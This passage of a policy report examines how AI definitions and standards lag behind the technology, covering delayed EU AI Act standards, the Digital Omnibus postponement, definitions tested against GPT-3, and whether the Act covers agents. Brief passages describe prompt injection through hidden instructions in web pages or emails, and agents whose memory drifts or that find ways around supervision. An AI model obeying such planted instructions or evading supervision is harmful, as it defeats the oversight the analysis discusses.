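| August 2025 | Second deadline passes; vote on the amendment opens | GPT-5: ECI 150, time horizon a little over two hours |
| November 2025 | Vote on the amendment closes | Gemini 3 Pro: ECI 153. Claude Opus 4.5: time horizon about five hours |
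| February 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6: ECI 155, time horizon over ten hours, with a wide margin of error |
| June 2026 | CEN and CENELEC approve the first standard for the AI Act | Claude Fable 5: ECI 162 |
| July 2026 | EU postpones the high-risk duties | |
| October 2026 | The first standard gains legal effect | |
| November 2026 | | Claude Fable 5.2: ECI 174 |
| March 2027 | Planned publication of the amendment | |

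The score of 174 comes from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem step by step before answering. Since the first of these models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model.

Most of the index's rise came after work on the amendment began. The index rose by less than three points in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It rose by more than 21 points between the start of the project and the close of the vote, and has risen by more than 20 points since then. A committee that had started the day after ChatGPT's release and finished in 18 months would have published before the first reasoning model appeared. Voting on the actual draft opened almost a year after that model appeared, yet none of the 17 new entries defines a reasoning model.

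Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data on each of four measures, including Epoch's own index and METR's, and checking how well each curve predicted the results of later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at those problems and no outside tools, and there was little data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models heavily because a computer can check the answers.

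An index of capabilities is a poor guide to how much a vocabulary needs rewriting. A reasoning model that scores 20 points more than GPT-4o is still a neural network that produces text, and most of the words for describing it are the same. A rule that depends on the kind of system may therefore still work unchanged, but a safety test designed for the weaker model becomes inadequate.

### Definitions that outlast the technology

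Some of the oldest entries have held up well. The 1995 vocabulary describes AI as a field concerned with systems that perform functions associated with human intelligence, such as reasoning and learning. Few people would object to that as a description of ChatGPT, which appeared 27 years later. ISO/IEC 22989 has defined "AI agent" since 2022, well before companies sold agents that browse the web and run code. Its definition, an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals, fits Claude Code.

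A robot vacuum cleaner also meets the definition. The definition has survived because it is so broad, and it doesn't help a regulator distinguish an agent that cleans a carpet from one that can break into a server. To judge whether a definition has aged badly, one has to apply it to a particular system and check whether the rule that relies on it leads to the right result. The number of years since publication can at most suggest which definitions to check.

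The publication record also leaves out a committee's informal updates. Engineers learn of a draft long before publication and may start to use its terms, and a regulator can borrow a newer definition from elsewhere. Delay matters more when a company or an authority cannot act until the text is official, which is much closer to the situation with the EU's harmonised standards.

### The EU's missing standards

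In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed.

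The European Commission had tried to save time by requesting standards before Parliament and Council agreed on the AI Act. Its request therefore concerned the proposal for the Act, as the Commission recalled in a later version. The committee spent more than a year working towards requirements that could still change. Starting early probably saved some time, but the experts had to check their drafts again once the final text appeared in July 2024.

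The European committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how organisations should manage AI, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. That standard deals mainly with an organisation's own objectives and risks, while the EU AI Act addresses harm to people from a particular product. The committee therefore wrote a separate standard for quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products in line with the law.

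That standard, EN 18286, was the first to be finished. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026. They had published it by the end of July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it. To give it legal effect, the Commission also had to cite it in the EU's Official Journal, which Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates to 14 October 2026.

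The standard took 41 months to go from request to legal effect and missed its first deadline by 18 months. Publication and the Commission's decision took up about the last four months. As of October 2026, the other standards were still in development, so a company could gain a presumption that its internal procedures were sound, but not, for example, that it had sound risk management or cybersecurity.

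### How missing standards postponed the law

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to delay them (ETUC, *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025).

The European Commission first proposed a flexible start date. The duties would apply once the Commission confirmed that enough standards and guidance existed, or on fixed dates if it never did. In *Omnibus VII* (2025), its slides for national governments, the Commission argued that the original timetable "did not match the time required for the implementation processes". The proposal would have tied a legal duty to the progress of a private committee, giving companies with members on that committee a reason to work slowly, although the fixed end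 dates limited how much they could gain.

Parliament and Council chose only fixed dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delays the duties for sensitive uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. Sources disagree on the adoption date. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026, while the Official Journal lists Parliament's vote on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and signature on 8 July. The Journal published the regulation on 24 July, nine days before the first duties would have applied.

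The EU amended a statute in a little over eight months, while its standards bodies needed more than three years for a single standard. The comparison is slightly unfair to the standards bodies, because a delay that most companies wanted was easier to agree on than a new technical requirement. But the legislature also banned nudification apps in the same regulation, so its speed was not limited to postponements.

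Missing standards were one cause of the postponement. The regulation's preamble also cites the late appointment of national authorities and the lack of other guidance. The law did not strictly need the standards, since companies can meet their duties without them, as the Commission noted in its slides. But each company would have had to work out for itself what "appropriate" human oversight or accuracy meant, at greater cost and with more risk of a fine. Large companies could have managed that more easily than small ones. For safety, a duty that companies interpret in different ways may still be better than none, and the preamble gives little sign that lawmakers weighed the harm that might occur during the extra 16 months.

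Until the postponed classification rules apply, no system legally counts as high-risk, so other parts of the Act that use the term have no practical effect, even though their own start dates have passed. One example is a person's right to an explanation of certain decisions made with a high-risk system.

For some products the delay will be permanent, because the regulation still exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system by then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Each month of postponement adds products to the exempt group. The exemption matters less for software that changes substantially with each update, but a company could put off a safety improvement if it feared the change would end the exemption.

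In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the postponement, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only bought itself more time. If she is right about the demands, companies will still struggle once the standards arrive. The new dates also leave little room for further delay. The regulation requires the Commission to ask for additional standards to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and older product laws, and those must build on the AI standards that are still unfinished.

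### Why committees take so long

The best evidence on delay comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which works much like a standards committee. It writes the internet's technical specifications by rough consensus, and it slowed down noticeably between 1993 and 2003. The economist Timothy Simcoe suspected that commercial conflict was the cause and investigated it in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012). Many early participants were academics with little to gain from one design over another, but later more of them worked for companies with a commercial stake in the choice.

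Simcoe used participants' e-mail addresses to estimate how commercial each IETF group was, a measure he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. More commercial groups took longer to agree on standards. To rule out other explanations, such as specifications getting harder, he compared proposed standards with documents that the IETF publishes for information only, which people have little reason to fight over. The pattern did not appear for the informational documents, which makes conflict over who gains a more convincing cause than complexity, at least for the internet.

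If the result carries over to AI, harmonised standards should be slow, because every requirement in them shifts costs between companies. A vocabulary standard should be easier, except for the definitions that legislators are likely to copy. The dates are not enough to test this. The first harmonised standard took 37 months from request to approval, and the generative AI amendment should take 34 months from start to publication, but these are single cases with different procedures and very different amounts of text.

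Publication dates also leave out abandoned projects. Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino's *Learning When to Quit* (2018) followed IETF proposals from their first draft, including those that were never published. It estimated that 60% were good enough to publish, but that only a third of the good ones survived the process. Experienced authors, and those who received more attention from other participants, found out sooner whether their idea would work. A standards body that gave up on difficult subjects, which are common in AI safety, would look fast if judged only by its publication dates.

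Simcoe could do his study because the IETF publishes its drafts and discussions. CEN and CENELEC keep theirs confidential, according to the trade unions' newsletter on the AI committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether commercial conflict, a shortage of experts or a hard technical problem delayed a particular standard. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's administration, that the Commission was doing too little to make the process open and accountable.

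The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and had reviewed their standards properly before approving them. The Ombudsman still made several suggestions for greater openness, which her office publicised two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Openness could slow a committee further, since more people would object to each draft, but it would also let researchers measure how long each stage takes. The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on her suggestions, and the Commission can only encourage CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, to open their procedures.

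## Comparing texts: whether AI laws covered foundation models

GPT-3 is a good test of how well the older definitions of AI cover foundation models. OpenAI released it in June 2020, ten months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. It could write essays, answer questions and translate, although nobody had trained it specifically for any of those tasks.

### Eight definitions in six years

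*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) compares more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and finds that most official definitions of AI derive from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries whose recommendations do not bind them. In May 2019 its members agreed to define an AI system as a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influencing real or virtual environments, in pursuit of objectives that humans define.

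The US Congress had written its own definition nine months earlier, in the defence act of August 2018. It has five alternative descriptions, one of which covers any artificial system that can learn from data and improve. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 copied the OECD's sentence almost word for word and borrowed three steps from the OECD's expert group: a system perceives its environment, turns those perceptions into a model, and uses the model to formulate options.

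The Commission's April 2021 proposal, which appears in the Council working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), defined an AI system as software that uses at least one technique from an annexed list and can generate "outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations". The proposed definition therefore listed "content" first among the outputs 19 months before ChatGPT was released.

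| Text | Outputs listed | Objectives | Techniques named |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, August 2018 | None | None | Machine learning and neural networks, as examples |
| OECD, May 2019 | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Human-defined | None |
| US AI Initiative Act, in force January 2021 | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Human-defined | None |
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Human-defined | A list in an annex |
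| Council text, December 2022 | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Given by humans | Machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
| Parliament text, June 2023 | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Explicit or implicit | None |
| OECD revision, November 2023 | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Explicit or implicit | None |
| AI Act, July 2024 | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Explicit or implicit | None |

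The OECD added "content" two and a half years after the Commission. The OECD's explanation of the change describes content as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so adding the word made explicit what those terms already covered.

The revision was quick for an international body. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a committee approved the new wording on 16 October 2023 and the OECD's governing council adopted it on 8 November, just over 11 months after ChatGPT's release. ISO and IEC plan to publish their own generative AI amendment more than three years after the OECD's adoption. The OECD's members had only one definition to agree on. They brought it forward from a wider review partly because the EU was finishing the AI Act and they wanted the two texts to match.

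Parliament's text is the exception. In June 2023, when generative AI dominated the debate, Parliament adopted a definition without the word "content" and, in the same vote, approved duties specific to foundation models. The word evidently mattered little to how strictly lawmakers treated these models.

### Applying three definitions to GPT-3

GPT-3 fits the OECD's 2019 definition fairly easily. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word, so its output is a series of predictions, and the resulting text can change what a website shows or what a reader does. Whether it meets the definition's requirement of human-defined objectives is less clear. OpenAI's engineers chose the training goal and users choose the task, but the OECD's explanation gives ChatGPT as an example of a system whose objectives nobody explicitly programmed. The 2023 revision removed that doubt by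 adding "implicit" objectives.

The 2020 US definition is harder to apply to GPT-3 because it also requires a system to perceive "real and virtual environments". If "and" means both, the definition excludes GPT-3, which has no sensors and takes in only text. A more sensible reading treats text as a view of the world, training as the step that turns it into a model, and answers as the options. A court would probably prefer that reading, but the extra steps made the definition less certain to cover GPT-3 than the sentence Congress copied.

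The Commission's 2021 definition fits GPT-3 best. GPT-3 is software, machine learning was on its annexed list, and the text GPT-3 generates is content. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 as a working service, which answers the objection that a file of trained parameters does nothing until other software runs it.

All three definitions thus cover GPT-3, which answers the first of the four questions for finding a gap. The second is whether the law imposes any duties, and neither American statute put duties on developers. The 2018 act organised the Defense Department's work on AI, and the 2020 act coordinated federal research. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 later borrowed the 2020 definition and added a new term for powerful foundation models, whose developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

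Most duties in the Commission's proposal depended on a system's "intended purpose", the use for which its provider supplies it. *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a briefing from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called this a hybrid approach because it combined a broad definition with specific categories of use. Software for sorting CVs was high-risk, but GPT-3 belonged to no category because it had no particular purpose. Its developer would have had to make sure that people knew they were talking to a machine, but only if it supplied a system meant to talk to people. A separate duty to label deceptive fakes fell on users and applied to images, audio and video, but not to text.

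### How general-purpose AI got its own chapter

Slovenia chaired the Council's negotiations in late 2021 and added an explicit exemption for general-purpose AI, which the proposal had not addressed. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) is dated 29 November, a year and a day before ChatGPT's release. Its preamble mentions "generative AI systems" and describes general-purpose AI as able to answer questions, translate and generate video. Under the text, such a system has no intended purpose, so selling one triggers no duty. A company that put it to a high-risk use would become its provider and take on all the duties, although it had not trained the model and might know little about the training data. The original developer would only have to cooperate "as appropriate".

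France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. The Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), circulated on 13 May, gave general-purpose AI systems their own definition and applied all or part of five of the seven high-risk requirements to them, including risk management and cybersecurity. It left out record-keeping and human oversight, which are hard to arrange without knowing how people will use the system.

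The French draft had two large exceptions. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt, so Mistral, a French company that released a strong foundation model in 2023 with a few dozen employees, would probably have had no duties. A provider of any size could also avoid the duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse. Because the duties depended on high-risk uses such as recruitment, they fitted a model's other dangers poorly. The provider of a model that could help hackers but had no high-risk use would have had no duties under this part of the draft.

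Under the Czech chair, national governments then agreed on a weaker version. In the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the Commission would first assess the impact and then specify which high-risk requirements applied, in a binding measure over which the member states would "keep the final say". National ambassadors settled the text on 18 November 2022, 12 days before ChatGPT's release, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) still objected to the draft in a statement issued the day ChatGPT came out. In the copy published by the Bulgarian Industrial Association, the federation argues that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicts the Act's risk-based approach and goes beyond the Commission's own proposal, which had left it out.

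Parliament was the first EU institution to respond after ChatGPT's release. Its committees agreed a text on 11 May 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023). The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, according to the lawyers' network GALA (2023). The text defined a foundation model by its broad training data, the generality of its output and its adaptability to many tasks. Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'* explains that providers would have new duties concerning design, development and data, however the model was used.

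In December 2023 the two institutions agreed on the present chapter, which keeps Parliament's focus on models but uses the Council's word "general-purpose". The 2022 definition depended on what the provider intended the system to do, and gave speech recognition as an example, whereas the final one depends on what the model can do. A program that only transcribes speech would have counted as general-purpose in 2022, but doesn't under the Commission's current guidelines. The negotiators also added the stricter class for models with systemic risk and its compute threshold.

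| Step | Months after the proposal | Duties on the developer of a text generator with no particular purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | 0 | At most, telling people that they are talking to a machine |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | 7 | None |
| French draft, May 2022 | 13 | Parts of the high-risk requirements, with wide exceptions |
| Council position, December 2022 | 19 | Some high-risk requirements, once the Commission specifies them |
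| Parliament position, June 2023 | 26 | Duties written for foundation models |
| Political agreement, December 2023 | 32 | Documentation, copyright and transparency; testing for the most capable models |
| Publication, July 2024 | 39 | The same, not yet in force |
| Duties begin, August 2025 | 51 | The same, without fines until August 2026 |

### Dropping the list of techniques

The other big change was to the definition of AI. The Commission's annex listed machine learning, logic-based methods and statistical methods, and the Commission could have updated it by delegated act. In its summary of the proposal, the European Parliament called this a "single future-proof definition of AI". Critics feared it covered ordinary software, since almost any spreadsheet uses statistics.

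The Slovenian draft kept the list but required that a system work out for itself how to reach its objectives. Nineteen months after the proposal, the Council deleted the annex along with the Commission's power to amend it. It put machine learning and logic-based approaches into the definition and explained both in the preamble. The new preamble still included some statistical methods, listing Bayesian estimation and logistic regression as examples of machine learning. Parliament removed all techniques from the definition, and the final Act mentions them only in its preamble.

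*The Challenge of Defining AI in the EU AI Act* (Boone, 2025) argues that the definition should be broad enough for future technology and that only the legislature should be able to change it, though a list that officials can amend may seem to protect better against lag. For foundation models, the choice between the two made no difference, because "machine learning" had covered them from the start. The final definition is so broad that the next technology is unlikely to fall outside it, and the Commission's power to update it would mostly have served to narrow it.

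### China's two sets of rules

China's internet regulator issued rules on "deep synthesis" on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Neuillé (2025), in *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation*, calls them a striking case of rapid obsolescence. The term "deep synthesis" never caught on, and the regulator soon wrote new measures on "generative AI", which took effect on 15 August 2023.

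The wording supports only part of this. The 2022 rules named text generation and question-and-answer dialogue among the techniques they covered, so they applied to chatbots from the beginning. The 2023 measures added duties, such as training models on data from lawful sources, and still rely on the 2022 rules for labelling generated images and video. As in Europe, the definition was adequate but the duties had to be extended. China did this much sooner because its regulator and a few ministries could issue the measures without a vote in the legislature.

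### The boundary between models and systems

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for models and systems, so the boundary between them has to be clear. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model but not an AI model. Sun and colleagues also searched three academic databases for definitions published since 2012, screening 896 papers and keeping 37. Those papers and the official documents yielded 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms, but only 43 of AI models.

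They found that the OECD's definition of a model had changed. In 2019 a model was a representation of a system's surroundings, which the system consulted before acting. That suited older robots and planning programs. By 2024 the OECD also used the word for any component that turns inputs into outputs, which suits GPT-3 better but makes the model hard to distinguish from the whole system. The OECD had no reason to mind because, unlike EU lawmakers, it was not allocating liability.

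Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds everything else, including the interface. By that definition, a company that retrains some of the parameters changes the model, while one that adds an output filter changes only the system. They show why this matters with an example from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023, citing the personal data used to train the underlying model. The authority let the service return after OpenAI gave users more information, but the data may still have been inside the model.

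The papers differ on whether regulating models is a good idea. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) compared how the two kinds of AI are built and sold, and asked which regulatory tools still work. Predictive AI has one task, such as scoring loan applicants, so an auditor can compare its predictions with known outcomes. Generative AI has no single task, and benchmarks of general abilities often predict performance on a real job poorly. The same model can also behave differently after a customer adapts it. Responsibility is spread across more companies, and the possible harms extend to areas such as copyright and weapons, each with its own experts.

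They conclude that rules aimed at generative models in general tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", and that regulators should usually target uses instead. This is close to the Commission's approach in 2021. They warn that companies can sidestep rules tied to a technique. When EU law restricted genetic engineering, for example, seed producers turned to inducing random mutations with chemicals or radiation. But they make an exception for severe and plausible harms, such as help with biological weapons, where rules on uses are impractical and waiting for the harm may be too late. The AI Act follows a similar division, with light duties for most models and testing only for the most capable. The exception matters more for safety than the general rule, because a law based on intended purpose does not address a model that is dangerous whatever its provider intended.

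### Was the legislature overtaken?

Verfassungsblog points out that the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act did not define general-purpose AI or anticipate the rise of systems like ChatGPT, and that this omission caused trouble in the final negotiations. Lawmakers wrote testing duties for the most capable models only after ChatGPT had made the stakes clear to them.

Slovenia's draft described generative and general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT, and France's proposed duties for it six months before. Lawmakers knew the technology existed and at first chose not to regulate its developers. They misjudged how much it would matter, and a better definition would not have prevented that.

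The late start did not obviously delay protection either. Parliament and Council had hoped to adopt the Act before the end of 2023. They reached political agreement that December and completed the adoption about half a year later. The general-purpose duties began in August 2025, while the high-risk duties, which were in the first draft, will begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Lawmakers corrected the text before any of it applied, so no EU rule in force was ever out of date on this point. On this evidence, the ordinary legislative process caught up, at least on paper. Still, the first duties on ChatGPT's developer under the Act began 32 months after the chatbot's release, and the Commission could not enforce them until 44 months after it.

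A comparison of texts can't show whether anyone behaved worse during those months. OpenAI had outside experts probe GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before releasing it in March 2023, though no AI statute required it. A developer may also ignore a legal duty, however well it is drafted. Comparing AI laws also misses older laws that don't mention AI. Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT within four months of its release, under a data protection law that the EU adopted in 2016.

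The EU was also lucky that the technology changed while the AI Act was still being negotiated. Parliament and Council later passed the Digital Omnibus within a year of its proposal. If they had passed the AI Act as quickly, they would have finished before May 2022, when a Council draft first gave substantial duties to developers of general-purpose AI.

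## Comparing texts: whether AI laws cover agents and models used in-house

The AI Act's definitions were broad enough to cover GPT-3, which only produced text. Since then, companies have begun selling agents that send emails, edit files and run code, and AI developers now do much of their own work with unreleased models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these systems and whether its duties make sense for them.

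### The dispute over agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page for companies with questions about the Act, the European Commission says the Act's definitions of GPAI models and AI systems are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It reasons that an agent typically contains a GPAI model and also counts as an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface, so the rules for models and for systems both apply. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also be decisive when the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission calls these views "only preliminary".

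Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to clarify its position and warned that the definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (2025). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has said that the law covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*.

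The wording of Article 3 gives Lagodinsky's worry little support. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) checked the definition of an AI system phrase by phrase and concluded that agents meet all of it. A system may have "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both agents that ask permission for every step and agents that never ask. Its outputs must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments", and deleting a file does that more directly than answering a question. The definition's list of outputs omits actions, but the list is illustrative, and an agent acts by generating an instruction that other software carries out.

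Most critics now argue about the duties instead. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, accept that the Act applies to agents in principle but think it falls short in practice. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but there is no correct answer to measure against when an agent allocates housing aid and must balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. The data rules are written for a fixed dataset that a company can clean before release, whereas an agent collects personal data as it works. The Act also requires a way to stop a high-risk system, which does not help much once an agent has placed an order that nobody can cancel.

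They also object that the Act's list of attacks that providers must guard against includes data poisoning but not prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. This objection is weaker because, as Nannini and colleagues describe the Act's cybersecurity duty, high-risk systems must resist any attempt by malicious third parties to alter their use, and a hidden instruction is such an attempt. The Act also partly addresses the point about irreversible actions by requiring oversight that matches the risk, which can mean that a person has to approve such actions beforehand.

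### Eleven descriptions of agentic AI

Osmond and Jego (2026) claim more broadly in *Mind the Gap* that no legal or policy framework they examined describes agents correctly. They compared eleven texts. Nine come from public bodies, including the AI Act (the only binding law of the eleven), the OECD's principles together with the G7's, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, and guidance from Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales. The other two are an academic paper about AI that obeys treaties and a Bank of Singapore press release about a tool that writes reports on the sources of clients' wealth.

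For comparison, the researchers wrote their own definition based on the documentation of six companies that develop agents, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. They then looked for technical mistakes in each text and sorted the mistakes into four kinds.

| Alleged mistake | Where Osmond and Jego find it | Effect on what the AI Act covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism: describing software as reasoning or judging | Most of the texts, such as the New South Wales guidance, in which agents "perceive, plan, reason, decide" | None, since Article 3 requires only that a system "infers" its outputs |
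| Architectural conflation: reserving "agentic AI" for several cooperating agents | The European Data Protection Supervisor and a Commission report on the agent market | None, since a single agent meets Article 3 |
| Levels-of-autonomy fallacy: treating autonomy as a matter of degree | The AI Act, NIST, the OECD and Singapore | None, since a low level of autonomy is enough |
| Learning-and-memory myth: describing stored notes as learning | New South Wales, New Zealand and the Bank of Singapore | None, since a system "may" adapt but need not |

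The mistakes don't exclude any agent from the AI Act, but they could affect guidance. A regulator who believed that only teams of agents were "agentic" might overlook a single powerful agent. Osmond and Jego also warn that regulators exempt simpler agents by defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5", but none of the definitions they quote uses numbered levels.

Their proposed definition describes an agent as "perceiving context", "planning" and "adapting its behaviour", much the same vocabulary that they criticise in others. They also write that an agent's permissions, surrounding code and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) strictly limit what it does. Nannini and colleagues disagree about the prompt. They argue that an instruction not to delete files is only text that the model may or may not follow, and that a reliable limit has to be in the software that gives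 the model its tools.

Osmond and Jego's main legal complaint is that the Act divides responsibility between a provider, who creates the foundation model, and a deployer, who uses it. They find no clear answer for a company that connects someone else's open model to a customer database and lets it act. But the Act distinguishes providers of systems from providers of models, and a company that builds such an agent for its own use is normally the system's provider. Article 25, which their survey doesn't discuss, also makes a deployer into a provider in some cases.

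Their argument that the danger of an agent depends on its permissions is stronger. An older model that can write to a live database may do more damage than the best model in a chat window. The AI Act's strictest duties for systems depend instead on the field of use. Nannini and colleagues sorted agents into nine categories and found that, under the Act, an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while a coding agent that can deploy software has only the transparency duties. When the European Commission prepared the proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no requirements.

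Other EU laws fill only part of this gap. Nannini and colleagues think the general law on consumer product safety probably does not apply to software sold on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does apply to such software, but it requires protection against intruders, not that an agent avoid harming people in normal operation. They conclude that no EU law sets advance requirements for an ordinary agent's safety in normal operation. The underlying model may still have to be tested if it counts as a systemic risk, but that testing happens before anyone knows which tools a customer will connect.

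### High-risk agents that nobody can track

In the same study, Nannini and colleagues concluded that a high-risk agent cannot meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. They worked from the Act, the code of practice and the January 2026 drafts of the European standards. Most of the drafts were confidential, so they inferred from the Act what any standard would have to require.

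The argument depends on a term in Article 3, "substantial modification". It means a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A substantial modification can require a new assessment. The rule suits software that changes through updates, but an agent can change without one. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases:

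- The agent chooses among documented tools or looks up documents. If the provider foresaw and tested this, nothing has been modified.
- The agent keeps training on new data, so that the model itself changes. This may be a substantial modification if the provider did not plan and test for it.
- The agent builds up a memory over many sessions, combines its tools in new ways or finds ways around supervision. The provider may be unable to tell whether this is normal variation or a real change.

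In the third case the provider cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed, and therefore cannot show that human oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring after release still meet the Act's standards. The example also counts against Osmond and Jego's argument that an agent with a memory "has not changed at all" because the model's parameters stay fixed. The same parameters can produce quite different decisions when the stored notes change.

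The logic is sound, but Nannini and colleagues overstate its immediate effect. They call it "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk", but the high-risk duties had not started in April 2026 and still have not. Their conclusion also applies only to agents that providers can't trace. A provider could save regular snapshots of an agent's memory, tools and permissions, compare the agent's behaviour with the original tests, and reassess it when the difference passes a set limit.

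This is not a gap in the law either, since lawmakers may well want to bar an agent from choosing job applicants if nobody can tell whether it has changed. The harder problem is that reliable methods for measuring drift hardly exist yet, particularly where several agents work together, so even a careful provider might be unable to prove that its agent is fine.

### An email assistant that screens job applicants

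Suppose a software company in Dublin sells an agent that reads a user's inbox and drafts replies. A haulage firm in Antwerp has 400 applications for ten driving jobs. Its office manager tells the agent to read the applications, rank the applicants and send rejections to the 300 ranked lowest.

A regulator would look for a system's **intended purpose** in the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents. Selecting job applicants is on the list of high-risk uses but drafting emails is not, so the Dublin company's main duties concern transparency, such as making sure people know when they are dealing with AI. If the company had advertised help with "any office task", a regulator could argue that recruitment was part of the purpose from the start. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general agents either to exclude high-risk uses, by contract and by technical limits,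 or to design for the strictest duties. The first option is much cheaper. The French draft of 2022 would have given developers of general-purpose AI a similar option to exclude high-risk uses.

At first the Dublin company is the provider and the haulage firm is the deployer. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider. The haulage firm would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and an assessment of whether the agent complies. The Dublin company would normally have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

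It is unclear whether typing one sentence into an agent "changes" its purpose. The drafters probably had in mind a company that plans to adapt or resell a product. But Article 25 refers to the purpose, not the code, so the better reading is that an instruction can be enough. If a court disagreed, nobody would count as the provider of a high-risk system, even though the agent was selecting whom to reject.

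To meet the human oversight requirement, the firm must enable a person to understand the agent's work, monitor it and intervene. Checking on Monday would be too late for applicants the agent rejected on Saturday, so someone should approve each rejection before it goes out. Writing "ask me first" in the instructions is not a dependable safeguard, so the firm needs a setting that stops the agent from sending anything without approval. Only the Dublin company can build that setting. Even then, approval provides little oversight if the manager clicks the button 300 times without reading.

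**Logging.** High-risk systems must record events so that people can later trace what happened. The mailbox shows which rejections the agent sent, but probably not which files it read before ranking an applicant, or whether a person or the agent started an action. Here too, the firm depends on records that an email product had little reason to keep.

**Substantial modification.** Suppose the firm obtains all this and its agent passes the assessment. The agent stores notes on which drivers the managers hired, and three months later it favours people who used to work for one competitor. If the firm foresaw that the agent would learn from past choices and tested for this, it may not need a new assessment, though it must still check for bias. Otherwise, the change is probably a substantial modification. If the firm never saved versions of the notes, it cannot tell which case applies, and its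 agent is one of those that Nannini and colleagues think cannot comply.

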